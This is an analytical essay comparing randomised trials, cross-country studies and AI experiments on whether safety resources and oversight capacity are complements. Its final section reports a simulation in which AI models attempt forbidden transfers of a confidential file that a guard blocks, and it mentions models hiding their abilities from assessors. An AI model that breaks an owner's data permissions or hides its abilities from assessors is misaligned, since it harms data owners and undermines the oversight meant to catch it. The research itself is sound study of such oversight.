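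## Randomised trials outside AI that combined resources with accountability

A developer that receives money for safety research may cut its own effort, and an inspectorate may be set up but change little. No one appears to have studied either problem in a randomised trial with AI developers. Economists have studied similar problems in developing countries, where books, pollution filters and clinics do little good unless teachers, factory owners and nurses use them properly.

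Of the four trials below, only the one in Tanzanian schools measured an interaction between resources and accountability. The two in the Indian state of Gujarat and the one in Rajasthan varied only accountability, so they can't show whether it makes resources more valuable. They do show what it takes for accountability to change behaviour, which inspectors would have to do to get AI developers to use safeguards.

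The mechanisms in these trials may carry over to AI, but there is little reason to expect effects of the same size. The trials covered hundreds of similar schools or factories that barely affected one another. Researchers could measure test scores and emissions within a year or two, whereas the AI accidents that matter most are rare. People also already knew how to teach reading or run a filter, while some AI safeguards don't work yet.

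### School grants and teacher bonuses in Tanzania

*Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2019) reports a factorial trial in 350 Tanzanian primary schools. The researchers randomly assigned 70 schools to a grant programme, 70 to a programme in which teachers could earn bonuses, 70 to both and 140 to neither. The large group with neither made each programme's own effect easier to measure, but made the estimate of their interaction slightly less precise.

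The grants were worth about 6 US dollars per pupil each year, and schools could spend them on books and other materials. Teachers in the first three grades earned about 3 dollars for each pupil who passed a basic test in a subject.

After two years, the grants alone had not improved learning. In schools with both programmes, scores were 0.23 standard deviations higher than in schools with neither, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The interaction between the programmes accounted for 0.18 of this gain, and their separate effects added up to only 0.05. Assuming grants alone had no effect, they raised scores by about 0.18 standard deviations where teachers also had bonuses.

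These results come from tests that did not affect teachers' pay. On the tests that determined the bonuses, pupils in schools with bonuses but no grants also did better. Bonuses alone therefore probably had some effect, although part of it may reflect preparation for those particular tests.

The researchers explain the result with a model of how teachers choose their effort. Without a bonus, teachers do enough to reach an acceptable level of learning. Better materials make that level easier to reach, so teachers work less and pupils learn no more. With a bonus, teachers gain from every further improvement in learning, so materials that make their effort more productive give them a reason to work harder.

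In a simplified version with invented numbers, learning equals effort multiplied by materials, and 12 units of learning are acceptable. A teacher without a bonus puts in 6 units of effort with 2 units of materials, but only 4 with 3 units, so learning stays at 12. If effort had stayed at 6, the extra materials would have raised learning to 18.

Now suppose a bonus is worth 3.5 to the teacher for each unit of learning, and effort e costs the teacher e²/2. The teacher does best by setting effort at 3.5 times the materials, which is 7 with 2 units of materials and 10.5 with 3. Learning is then 14 with the old materials and 31.5 with the new ones.

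Bonuses are an unusual form of accountability, however, and most inspectors enforce a rule instead. The same example gives very different interactions for different rules:

| | Learning with 2 units of materials | Learning with 3 units of materials | Interaction with materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accountability | 12 | 12 | – |
| Bonus for learning | 14 | 31.5 | +17.5 |
| Inspectors enforce learning of at least 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
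| Inspectors enforce effort of at least 7 | 14 | 21 | +7 |

The extra resources add something where inspectors enforce a minimum effort but nothing where they enforce a minimum result, as in the previous section's example of a charity and a company. The Tanzanian result is therefore evidence that resources and rewards for results can be complements, but it is weaker evidence about a regulator that only checks whether a product is safe enough.

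A developer with a fixed idea of how safe its product needs to be is like a teacher without a bonus, or the customers in Tsoy's model. A safety grant might help if the developer gained from every further reduction in risk, but rewarding those reductions would require measuring them. Tanzanian teachers' bonuses depended on tests that thousands of children could take every year. Nobody can count avoided catastrophes that way, and a bonus based on a safety benchmark would encourage developers to train for the benchmark.

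The combined result suggests that the money could improve learning when teachers had a reason to use it, because grants that bought nothing useful would not have added anything in the schools with bonuses either. Schools may still have spent the money poorly, or parents may have bought fewer books once the school could buy them, and either could help explain why the grants failed on their own.

Mbiti and colleagues caution that running both programmes cost more than running the bonuses alone, and that spending the whole sum on larger bonuses might have been as cost-effective. They can't rule this out because the trial tested only one size of bonus.

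### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1996, a court in Gujarat set up a system of private pollution audits in which plants chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors visit each highly polluting plant three times a year, measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, about 480 US dollars at the time, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator regarded the reports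 as useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system in 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the reform and left 240 under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
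- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors or the regulator, to check how accurate ordinary audits were. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings.

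Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with only 14% for the engineers.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so more skilled auditors can't explain the change. For a funder of governing capacity, this means inspectors' working terms can matter as much as their number or training.

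Plants under the reform also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. These penalties were a credible threat because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of the plants in the year before the trial.

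Honest reports may therefore reduce emissions only if a regulator can act on them. A body that can only publish its findings might get equally honest audits without any fall in emissions. The trial doesn't test this directly, because the same regulator, with the same powers, supervised both groups.

The researchers also call the parts of their reform complementary. They argue that higher pay without repeat measurements would leave auditors free to take side payments from plants. Repeat measurements would provide only weak incentives if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Randomly assigned auditors would still have reason to cut corners if their fees didn't cover the cost of the work.

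This is plausible, but the trial tested the reform only as a package. Measuring every interaction among its four parts would have required 16 groups, with about 30 plants in each. A non-randomised study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, which Duflo and colleagues cite, provides some support. It found that higher wages in Buenos Aires hospitals reduced corruption in purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

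AI developers also have a say in who examines them, as with OpenAI's embedded assessors and Britain's AI Security Institute. An assessor who depends on a developer's goodwill for future access has some reason to be lenient, even if the developer pays no fee. A public body could reduce that pressure by choosing the assessors and having another team repeat a random fifth of their tests.

But the repeat tests would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where two engineers could sample the same chimney with the same equipment. Researchers have no equally standard way to measure whether a model is hiding its abilities, so two teams could report different results because one was lenient or because they used different methods. It would be hard to design a payment formula that distinguishes between these cases.

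### Why more inspections may add little

The same researchers also tested whether the regulator could reduce pollution by visiting plants more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes the trial, which doubled the inspection rate at the chosen plants but required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The sample was larger, with 480 plants in the programme and 480 outside it. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which group an inspection report came from.

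The extra inspections improved compliance only slightly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* that the inspections raised the share of readings within the legal limit by 3.7 percentage points, from about 61%. The standard error was 2.1 points, so the effect is significant only at the 10% level. The inspections had no detectable effect on the share of readings below two, five or ten times the limit, so there is no sign that they changed the behaviour of the worst polluters.

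The researchers attribute this to poor targeting. An inspector on a random visit will often find a plant that is within the limit or only slightly above it. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it concentrates on those it suspects of the worst violations. In the researchers' simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

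There is direct evidence that the regulator had some idea which plants polluted more. Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at the end of the trial and kept the results from the regulator, but over the following year it still inspected the dirtier plants more often. When they sorted plants into bands by how far emissions exceeded the limit, each higher band received about 0.17 more inspections a year, against an average of 1.4. The regulator's information was still poor overall, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would lower emissions.

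An inspection is also only the start of a long process. One plant in the records was inspected in September 2008. The regulator ordered it to close in January 2009, and the plant installed new equipment two weeks later. After two more inspections, the regulator ordered it to close again in May, and the plant changed its production process. The regulator withdrew the order in late June, more than nine months after the first inspection.

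Most exchanges ended sooner, because the regulator left the plant alone about 83% of the time after an inspection or a plant's reply. It did so roughly 70% of the time even when the last reading was more than five times the limit. Sometimes the plant had already installed equipment, but many violations led to no further action. Doubling the number of visits without increasing the staff who follow them up may simply produce more reports that nobody acts on.

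The number of inspections is therefore a poor measure of governing capacity. In the earlier model of enforcement, inspectors raised the use of safeguards from 40% to 80%, and the interaction with better safeguards was 2.4 percentage points of risk. If developers responded as weakly as Gujarat's plants did to the extra visits, use would rise by only 3.7 points and the interaction would be about 0.2 points. The interaction would be small because the extra spending had bought little capacity, but a researcher who knew only that inspections had doubled might conclude that safeguards and governing capacity hardly interact.

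A government that doubled its number of AI model tests could run into the same problem if it spread them evenly over every release. Testers would probably find more if they could concentrate on suspicious models, but they would need to know which models to suspect. Much of that information is in companies' training logs and internal incident reports. An inspectorate with few testers and good access to those records could be more effective than a larger one that sees only finished products.

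The case for random visits is stronger when inspectors might be corrupt or when a company can predict whom inspectors will target. The Gujarat trial both added inspections and removed discretion over the added ones. No group of plants received the same number of extra visits chosen by the regulator, so the comparison between random and chosen visits relies on the researchers' model.

Poor enforcement can also make a government less willing to regulate. Lecture slides from the IGC (2023), a research centre on economic growth, describe India's environmental rules as costly and bad at getting plants to cut pollution, with large but infrequent penalties. The slides argue that policymakers will choose less regulation when it is this inefficient. They add that weak monitoring also hinders theoretically better instruments, such as markets in pollution permits, which still need reliable measurement.

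### Combining the two Gujarat reforms

The audit and inspection trials overlapped in a factorial design. Among the plants that required audits, 117 had both reforms, 116 had only the audit reform, 120 had only the extra inspections and 120 had neither. However, both reforms were forms of governing capacity.

The estimates in the supplement by Duflo and colleagues imply these shares of pollution readings within the legal limit:

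| | Usual inspections | More inspections |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual audits** | 61.4% | 65.1% |
| **Reformed audits** | 64.3% | 64.3% |

Extra inspections raised compliance by 3.7 points under the usual audits and by almost nothing under the reformed ones. The interaction of −3.7 points would make the two reforms substitutes. One possible explanation is that a plant that already expects an honest audit learns little new from the threat of another visit.

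But the standard error of the interaction is 3.5 points, so the data are consistent with anything from about −11 to +3 points. That range includes strong substitution, no interaction, and a complementarity about as large as the effect of either reform alone. Even with hundreds of plants in total, the trial couldn't determine whether the interaction was positive or negative, which is the problem of precision that Gelman's calculations predict.

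The choice of outcome also matters here, because an analyst who looked only at compliance would rate the two reforms about equally, though the audit reform did far more to reduce the most dangerous emissions. The audit reform clearly lowered average pollution but raised compliance by only 2.9 points, with a standard error of 2.6. A very dirty plant can halve its emissions and still break the law. With neither reform, about 2.5% of readings were above ten times the limit. The audit reform lowered that share by an estimated 1.7 points, while extra inspections left it unchanged.

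The researchers also tested a letter reminding plants of their legal obligations, which the regulator sent to some of them shortly before the final measurements. The letter had no significant effect, with or without extra inspections, and the interaction was close to zero (−0.3 points, standard error 3.5). A letter costs almost nothing, so this is weak evidence about substantial spending on either side.

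The Tanzanian school trial's clear positive result doesn't establish that resources and accountability are usually complements. The Tanzanian researchers designed their study to look for complementarities and put the word in its title, while the Gujarat interaction appears in a supplementary table meant to check a different result. If researchers tend to publicise positive interactions and leave the others in appendices, readers will think too favourably of combined programmes.

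### Nurses in Rajasthan

Governing capacity can also work at first and then fade. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) studied government nurses in Rajasthan who were often absent from their small public clinics. A non-governmental organisation recorded the nurses' attendance, and the government agreed to punish those who attended least.

At first the system was very effective. Nurses came to work more often when absence could cost them money, so the problem can't have been only a lack of nurses willing or able to do the job. After a few months, however, the local health administration began to let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", when they were allowed to be away from the clinic. Eighteen months after it began, the programme had become completely ineffective.

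This could happen even if the monitors stayed accurate, because the administration decided which recorded absences counted. The organisation supplied the tools and staff for monitoring, but officials kept the authority to punish. Those officials had to work with the nurses and may have had little wish to discipline them.

The trial didn't vary the clinics' drugs, equipment or other resources, so it can't show whether these were more useful when nurses were monitored. It does show that any such interaction could change over time. Suppose inspectors double the use of safeguards for six months, which gives the interaction of 2.4 points from the earlier model, and then have no effect for the next twelve. The average interaction over the 18 months is only 0.8 points. A study of only the first six months would overstate this average threefold, while a study of only the last six would find no interaction.

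The Rajasthan programme also differs from the Tanzanian one in who controlled the consequences. In Tanzania, an outside organisation, Twaweza, ran the bonus scheme, so school officials couldn't quietly excuse teachers from its terms. A government that took over such a scheme might face pressure to pay every teacher. If it did so, pay would no longer depend on results, and the complementarity measured in the trial could disappear.

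AI oversight that depends on a developer's cooperation could weaken in a similar way. The company might keep its assessors but classify more of its models as outside their remit, or approve more exceptions to a rule about testing before release. Counting assessors or completed reports would miss this, so tracking the number of exemptions month by month would be a better early sign. The Rajasthan programme would have looked successful if its evaluation had stopped after the first few months.

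## Comparisons across countries and organisations

Comparisons across countries or organisations cover far more settings than the single-country trials in Tanzania and India. But governments and hospitals choose their own spending, so unobserved differences between them can produce an apparent joint effect. Most of this evidence comes from health care and foreign aid. The one study about AI covers publicly recorded failures, not spending on safety.

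### Health budgets and the quality of government

Rajkumar and Swaroop (2008), in *Public spending and outcomes*, asked whether public health spending saves more children in better-governed countries. They used 228 observations from 91 rich and poor countries in 1990, 1997 and 2003, and fitted the equation

ln M = δ₀ + δ₁ ln Y + δ₂ ln H + δ₃G + δ₄(G × ln H) + other factors

M is the number of children per 1,000 who die before age five, Y is income per person, H is public health spending as a share of national income, and G is a governance score. The other factors include female literacy, income inequality and ethnic divisions. In the main version, G is a corruption rating from a firm that advises international businesses, and it runs from 0 (most corrupt) to 6 (least corrupt).

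Because M and H are both in logarithms, δ₂ + δ₄G is the percentage change in child mortality associated with a 1% rise in health spending. The estimates were 0.083 for δ₂ and −0.087 for δ₄, and only δ₄ was statistically significant. At the average corruption score of 3.24, 1% more spending is therefore associated with 0.20% lower mortality. This rises to 0.32% at a score of 4.65, one standard deviation better, and falls to 0.08%, which is not distinguishable from zero, at 1.83, one standard deviation worse. Using a rating of the quality of the bureaucracy instead gave similar results, with a δ₄ of −0.12.

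Rajkumar and Swaroop misstate the units in their text. They write that mortality falls by 0.32% when health spending rises by one percentage point of national income, but the 0.32% is for a 1% rise in the spending share, for example from 3.31% of national income to 3.34%. A full percentage point would be a 30% increase in the share for the average country in the sample. With good governance, mortality would then be about 8% lower, so the text understates the estimated effect by a factor of about 25.

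The coefficients also give all four quantities in the interaction formula. Suppose four countries are alike in everything but health spending and corruption, and 100 of every 1,000 children die where spending is low and corruption is high:

| Deaths per 1,000 children | Corruption score 1.83 | Corruption score 4.65 |
|---|---|---|
| **Health spending 2% of national income** | 100 | 91.8 |
| **Health spending 4% of national income** | 94.9 | 73.5 |

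Doubling spending alone prevents 5.1 deaths per 1,000 children, better governance alone prevents 8.2, and both together prevent 26.5. That is about 13 more than the sum of their separate effects, so the two are complements in numbers of deaths as well as in proportions.

Primary schooling showed the same pattern in a smaller sample of 101 observations from 57 countries. In countries with good governance, 1% more spending was associated with a 0.70% fall in the share of children who failed to complete five years of school. In countries with average or poor governance, the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

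Theft could explain this interaction only if badly governed countries lose a larger share of extra money than of the money already in the budget. That could happen if officials find it easier to divert an increase than to divert salaries they already have to pay. Losing a fixed share of every budget would not produce the interaction. Rajkumar and Swaroop cite a survey of 250 Ugandan primary schools, which on average received only 13% of the money budgeted for their costs other than wages. If 87% always disappeared, a 1% larger budget would still deliver 1% more money to schools, and the percentage effect would be the same as in a country without theft.

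Better-governed countries also tend to be richer, and may have better-trained doctors and teachers. When Rajkumar and Swaroop added the product of spending and income to the health equation, δ₄ barely changed. They also tried to isolate differences in spending that stem from a country's legal tradition. This raised δ₄ to −0.26 without changing its sign. But the new coefficients imply that 1% more spending lowers mortality by about 0.4% even in badly governed countries, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that spending there achieves virtually nothing. Rajkumar and Swaroop accept that legal tradition is an imperfect tool, and it could affect child mortality in ways other than through spending.

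The comparison with AI is loose. In these countries, the score measures the quality of the same government that spends the money. A regulator that checks a private developer is separate from that developer, and a general corruption rating gives little indication of whether the regulator has enough technical staff.

### Other countries, other measures

Hu and Mendoza (2013), in *Public health spending, governance and child health outcomes*, re-examined the question with data on 136 countries from 1960 to 2005. They found that health spending and governance both matter for child mortality, but their results on the interaction between the two were mixed. They concluded that the earlier evidence was less conclusive than it had seemed.

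In a 2010 draft, *Public Spending, Governance and Child Health Outcomes*, Hu and Mendoza found the expected interaction between spending and governance when they compared countries with one another. The results became mixed when they used as much variation over time as possible and tried other measures of governance.

Makuta and O'Hare studied 43 countries in sub-Saharan Africa in *Quality of governance, public spending on health and health status*, and their conclusions are closer to Rajkumar and Swaroop's. They reported that 1% more health spending lowers child mortality by about 0.09% where governance is weak and 0.18% where it is good.

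| | Countries and years | Governance measures | Source of the comparison | Interaction for child mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajkumar and Swaroop | 91 countries; 1990, 1997 and 2003 | Corruption and bureaucracy ratings | Differences between countries and changes over time | Found with both measures |
| Hu and Mendoza | 136 countries; 1960–2005 | Several, including a rating of budget openness | Each kind of difference, in separate analyses | Found between countries, mixed over time |
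| Makuta and O'Hare | 43 African countries; 1996–2011 | Five World Bank indicators | Changes within each country | Found with three of the five |

Following each country over time removes the influence of hidden traits that stay constant, such as geography or colonial history. If the interaction then disappears, those traits may have produced it. But because governance changes slowly, this method could also easily miss a real interaction. For example, if 80% of the variation in governance scores comes from lasting differences between countries, 10% from real change and 10% from measurement error, then half of the variation left after removing the lasting differences is error. Hu and Mendoza also suggest that their spending and governance figures may only partly capture the true resources and institutions.

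The African study shows that an interaction can still appear under this stricter comparison, but its evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. Judging by the standard errors, two of the three interactions for child mortality are significant only at about the 10% level. The third, with control of corruption, is practically zero, although this measure is the closest to Rajkumar and Swaroop's main one. When the outcome is life expectancy, the interaction with control of corruption becomes significant, but the one with government effectiveness no longer is.

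The effect sizes are also doubtful. Makuta and O'Hare put the region's average governance score at about −0.7. With that average and their published coefficients for government effectiveness, 1% more spending lowers mortality by 0.04% under weak governance and 0.12% under good governance, rather than the 0.09% and 0.18% they report. Spending still lowers mortality more under good governance, but their claim that it is twice as effective in well-governed countries needs more support.

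A narrower measure of governance may better reflect governing capacity. *Public Financial Management, Health Financing and Under-Five Mortality* uses ratings of how well governments manage their budgets, with 215 observations. A one-unit higher rating is associated with about 14 fewer child deaths per 1,000 births, and with 17 fewer in countries where at least 75% of health spending passes through the government. The larger association is plausible, since financial controls in those countries cover more of the money. This is only indirect evidence that the two kinds of spending are complements, because the share of spending that passes through government is not the same as the amount spent.

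### How a result about foreign aid came apart

Rajkumar and Swaroop took their approach from research on foreign aid, where a similar interaction had already been questioned. In *Aid, policies, and growth* (2000), Burnside and Dollar reported that aid raises economic growth in developing countries with good fiscal, monetary and trade policies but has little effect where policies are poor. If that is right, donors should give selectively to countries with good policies. Aid agencies, policymakers and the press quickly took up the finding.

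The policy index combined the government's budget balance, inflation and openness to trade. The coefficient on the product of aid and policy was 0.19 and clearly significant in the version of the regression that later became the focus of the dispute.

Easterly, Levine and Roodman (2003), in *New Data, New Doubts*, kept the equation and rebuilt the data from the original sources. They filled gaps and extended the period from 1993 to 1997, which raised the number of observations from 275 in 56 countries to 356 in 62, before removing outliers. Their estimates for the same coefficient were:

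| Data, with outliers removed | Observations | Coefficient on aid × policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 270 | 0.19 (significant) |
| Rebuilt data, original countries and years | 268 | 0.34 (significant) |
| Rebuilt data, original countries, years to 1997 | 310 | 0.30 (just short of significance) |
| Rebuilt data, all countries, original years | 291 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Rebuilt data, all countries, years to 1997 | 345 | −0.15 (not significant) |

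The original result depended on which countries were in the sample. It was not a simple mistake, since Easterly and colleagues could reproduce it. Burnside and Dollar (2004), in a reply also titled *Aid, Policies, and Growth*, traced the change to eight added countries that contributed about 25 observations. Six of the observations that lowered the coefficient most came from Jordan, Papua New Guinea and Uganda. Jordan and Papua New Guinea had grown slowly despite fairly good policies and plenty of aid, while Uganda had grown quickly with a low value of aid multiplied by policy.

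The original finding was fragile even without new countries. According to the reply, the interaction coefficient in the original data was 0.013 with all 275 observations and 0.19 after Burnside and Dollar excluded five outliers. They had also obtained a significant interaction with all the observations by adding a term for the square of aid multiplied by policy. In the expanded data, both terms changed sign.

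Burnside and Dollar doubted that policy is irrelevant to whether aid works. They grouped countries in the new data by aid level and policy quality, after allowing for other traits. Among countries with good policy, growth was 1.21 percentage points above expectation with high aid and 0.82 above with low aid. Among those with poor policy, it was 1.00 below with high aid and 0.80 below with low aid. The interaction formula gives 1.21 − 0.82 + 1.00 − 0.80 = +0.59 points. If the four estimates are treated as independent, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the true interaction could be positive or negative.

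Burnside and Dollar also pointed to case studies in which money for corrupt governments brought no lasting benefit. *Aid, Policies, and Growth: Revisiting the Evidence* used data from the 1990s and again found that the effect of aid depends on institutions and policies. Easterly and colleagues did not argue that aid is ineffective, only that there should be less confidence that its effect depends on policy.

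This history is a reason for caution about the health results. Rajkumar and Swaroop found that their interactions held when they dropped each country in turn, although the significance varied. But the problem with the aid result came from several countries missing from the data, which this test can't detect. A comparison of AI developers would be much more sensitive to which companies were included, because there are so few that one unusual company could determine the sign of the interaction.

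### Security technology in American hospitals

Organisations can buy safeguards and then fail to use them properly. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) examined this possibility in more than 5,000 US hospitals between 2005 and 2013. It distinguishes substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds a technology into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which a hospital adopts it mainly to look responsible to regulators and others.

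The study measured investment by counting how many of ten security technologies a hospital used, including firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection systems. This count does not measure how much money the hospital spent. The outcome was whether a publicly announced data breach affected the hospital in a given year.

Angst and colleagues had no direct measure of how seriously a hospital took its security, so they used a statistical model to divide hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over time. One group's risk rose steeply and the other's levelled off after 2006. They labelled the first group symbolic adopters and the second substantive adopters, partly because the first contained more of the hospitals they expected to adopt symbolically, such as small, old and for-profit ones. Contrary to their prediction, teaching hospitals were more often in the substantive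 group.

The study concludes that symbolic adoption makes security investments less effective. In the symbolic group, the association between technologies and breaches worsened significantly over time. The change was not significant in the substantive group, but more technology did not reduce breaches there either.

The published coefficients don't establish the difference that this conclusion needs. The model measures the effect of one extra technology on the logarithm of the odds of a breach:

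| | Symbolic adopters | Substantive adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in 2005 | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| Change per year (standard error) | 0.06 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| Implied effect in 2013 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The yearly changes differ by 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.03 if the estimates are independent. Although only one of the changes is statistically significant, the difference between them is not. The levels show the opposite pattern, since by 2013 one more technology was associated with 43% higher odds of a breach among symbolic adopters and 72% higher odds among substantive adopters.

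Symbolic adopters suffered more breaches in later years, and Angst and colleagues confirm this for hospitals with the average number of technologies. But this difference between the groups does not show that the effect of technology differed between them. The difference also results partly from the method, because the model formed the groups from their breach histories.

The distinction between symbolic and substantive adoption remains useful for AI. A developer that installs a monitoring system but ignores its alerts has bought a safety measure without the capacity to use it. To test whether this capacity makes safeguards more effective, researchers would need to measure it separately from incidents, for instance by counting the alerts that staff investigate.

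Another puzzling result is that hospitals with more security technology had more breaches. Angst and colleagues got much the same results when they varied the timing of investments and breaches in their model, which suggests that hospitals were not simply buying security after being attacked. They propose that publicity about advanced security attracts hackers, or that heavy protection signals valuable data. Intrusion detection systems may also reveal breaches that a less protected hospital would miss.

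Even the rule for counting breaches makes a large difference. Angst and colleagues counted a breach at a parent company as affecting all its hospitals, since most hospitals shared patient records within their group. They found 515 affected hospitals between 2005 and 2010, while an earlier study using the same databases found 234.

### Fewer recorded AI failures

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, examines this problem of records in AI. Niu studies ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 to see whether countries with more advanced digital administration have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. The failures come from the AI Incident Database, which compiles cases from news reports and other public sources. Niu measures digital administration with a United Nations index of how extensive and sophisticated a government's online services are.

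Niu compared each country with itself over time, using the previous year's index. A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of 10 percentage points in the probability that the database recorded any incident in a given year. With only 80 observations, this estimate is uncertain, ranging from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of 1 point. A second method gave a clearer result, but it could use only six of the ten countries.

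The title refers to chancellors in imperial China, who could gain power over an emperor by controlling which reports reached him. Niu argues that a modern digital administration can similarly absorb complaints and errors before they become public. Fewer recorded failures could mean that problems stay hidden or that officials solve them early, and Niu acknowledges that it's impossible to tell which from the data.

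Niu also found no link between the index and the number of incidents per million people, and interprets this as a sign that administration affects whether failures surface at all, not how many there are. The evidence for this interpretation is weak. Niu says the comparison covers only years with a recorded incident, but the results table lists 80 observations, the same number as for the full sample. Fewer recorded incidents could also mean either that systems are safer or that fewer of their failures are reported.

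Two scandals show that serious harm can occur even when few problems have been reported. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system issued debt notices to welfare recipients, who then had to prove the notices wrong. In the Netherlands, rigid enforcement and weak safeguards in the childcare benefits system led to errors that went uncorrected for a long time. Both countries rank very high for digital government. These cases are known because they eventually became public, so they can't show how often a lack of reported problems is misleading.

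The study also provides little direct evidence about governing capacity in the sense used for AI safety. A government may run excellent online tax and benefit services without employing anyone who can test an advanced model. Because the study doesn't measure safety spending, its results can't show an interaction between that spending and governing capacity.

They do add to the earlier warning about using incident counts to look for complementarity. In that example, governing capacity brought more incidents to light, but an administration that settles complaints privately brings fewer to light.

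Suppose again that safety measures halve actual incidents and governing capacity prevents none, so the true interaction is zero. The table shows what an incident database would contain in two situations. In the first, the database records 60% of incidents without governing capacity but 30% with it, because officials keep complaints inside the administration. In the second, safety measures produce logs that reveal incidents only if inspectors read them, so the database records 60% of incidents when both safety measures and governing capacity are present and 20% otherwise.

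| | True incidents | Recorded, when officials keep complaints private | Recorded, when inspectors read safeguard logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Safety measures only | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Governing capacity only | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Both | 50 | 15 | 30 |

When officials keep complaints private, capacity seems to prevent half of all incidents, and the interaction appears to be −15. Capacity looks like a substitute for safety measures only because it hides incidents instead of preventing them.

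When inspectors read the logs, the combination looks worse than doing nothing, with 30 recorded incidents rather than 20, and the apparent interaction is −20. Using ratios gave the right answer in the earlier example but doesn't help here. Safety measures seem to halve incidents without inspectors and to triple the recorded count from 10 to 30 when inspectors arrive, although the true number stays at 50.

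A second source of records can help estimate the share of incidents missing from the first. Suppose a news database contains 40 incidents, a confidential reporting scheme contains 30, and 12 appear in both. The news database then contains 40% of the scheme's incidents. If the two sources are independent, it also contains about 40% of all incidents, so the true total is about 100. If both tend to record the same conspicuous failures, the total is higher than that. An administration that keeps a problem out of the news may also keep it out of the reporting scheme.

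## Experiments, expert panels and simulations about AI

Researchers cannot randomly assign AI developers to spend more on safety measures or on inspection. They can, however, run thousands of copies of an AI model under whatever rules they like, which should make a factorial experiment inexpensive to run. Yet none of the AI studies below contains all four situations in the interaction formula (neither kind of spending, safety measures only, governing capacity only, and both). Two contain three, and the auditing studies vary only the components of governing capacity.

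### A written rule and a guard

Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, came closest, with 5,280 short simulated episodes. In the main study, an AI model plans a piece of office work that involves a confidential file. Passing the file to another organisation often pays best, but the file's owner forbids this without approval. Abdullah X ran 384 episodes under each of six arrangements:

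| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation, out of 384 |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permissions | 7 |
| Detailed written constitution | 0 |
| Weaker guard | 22 |
| Stronger guard | 0 |

The constitution works as a safety measure because it makes the model less likely to attempt a violation. The guard is software that checks each action before it takes effect and can block it, so it stands in for governing capacity.

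The experiment fits the distinction between safety and capacity only loosely, because blocking software in a real company would itself be a safeguard, and someone would need the authority to insist on it. The instructions for agents under the stronger guard also contained part of the rule, so that group isn't a clean case of capacity alone. With those caveats, the experiment had groups with neither, with safety only and with capacity only, but no group with both the constitution and a guard.

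Adding that group would have shown little about complementarity, because the constitution and the stronger guard each prevented all 46 violations that occurred without any rule. To be complements, the two together would have to prevent more than 92, which was impossible with only 46 to prevent. If the combination also prevented all 46, the interaction would be 46 − 46 − 46 = −46 episodes, or −12 percentage points. The two would look like perfect substitutes in this test even if each made the other more effective in a harder one.

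Combining the weaker measures would leave slightly more room for complementarity. Separately, the short rule prevented 19 of the 46 violations and the weaker guard prevented 24, for a total of 43. The two would be complements only if fewer than 3 violations remained when they were used together. If they failed independently, about 13 would remain, and the interaction would be −10.

Abdullah X also tried harder cases with three other models. The violation rate rose to 40% with no rule, but there were still no violations under the constitution or the stronger guard. On reworded versions of the tasks, the rate was 1.7% under the constitution and 25% with no rule. Adding a guard to the constitution could therefore have lowered the rate by at most 1.7 percentage points.

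In the main study, the constitution and the stronger guard each resulted in zero violations, but in different ways. Under the constitution, the models never attempted a violation. Under the stronger guard, they attempted violations in 51 episodes. The guard blocked every attempt, and in 44 of those episodes the model then finished the job properly. If a company switched to a model that followed written rules less closely, the constitution might stop working while the guard still worked. The case for having both rests on that kind of uncertainty, which a test of seven models can't measure.

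The model fees for all 5,280 episodes came to about 3 dollars, so another 384 for the missing group would have cost roughly 22 cents, too little to explain its absence. Abdullah X plans a factorial experiment that separately varies what the models are told about the policy, what the guard checks and whether the models are told how the guard works.

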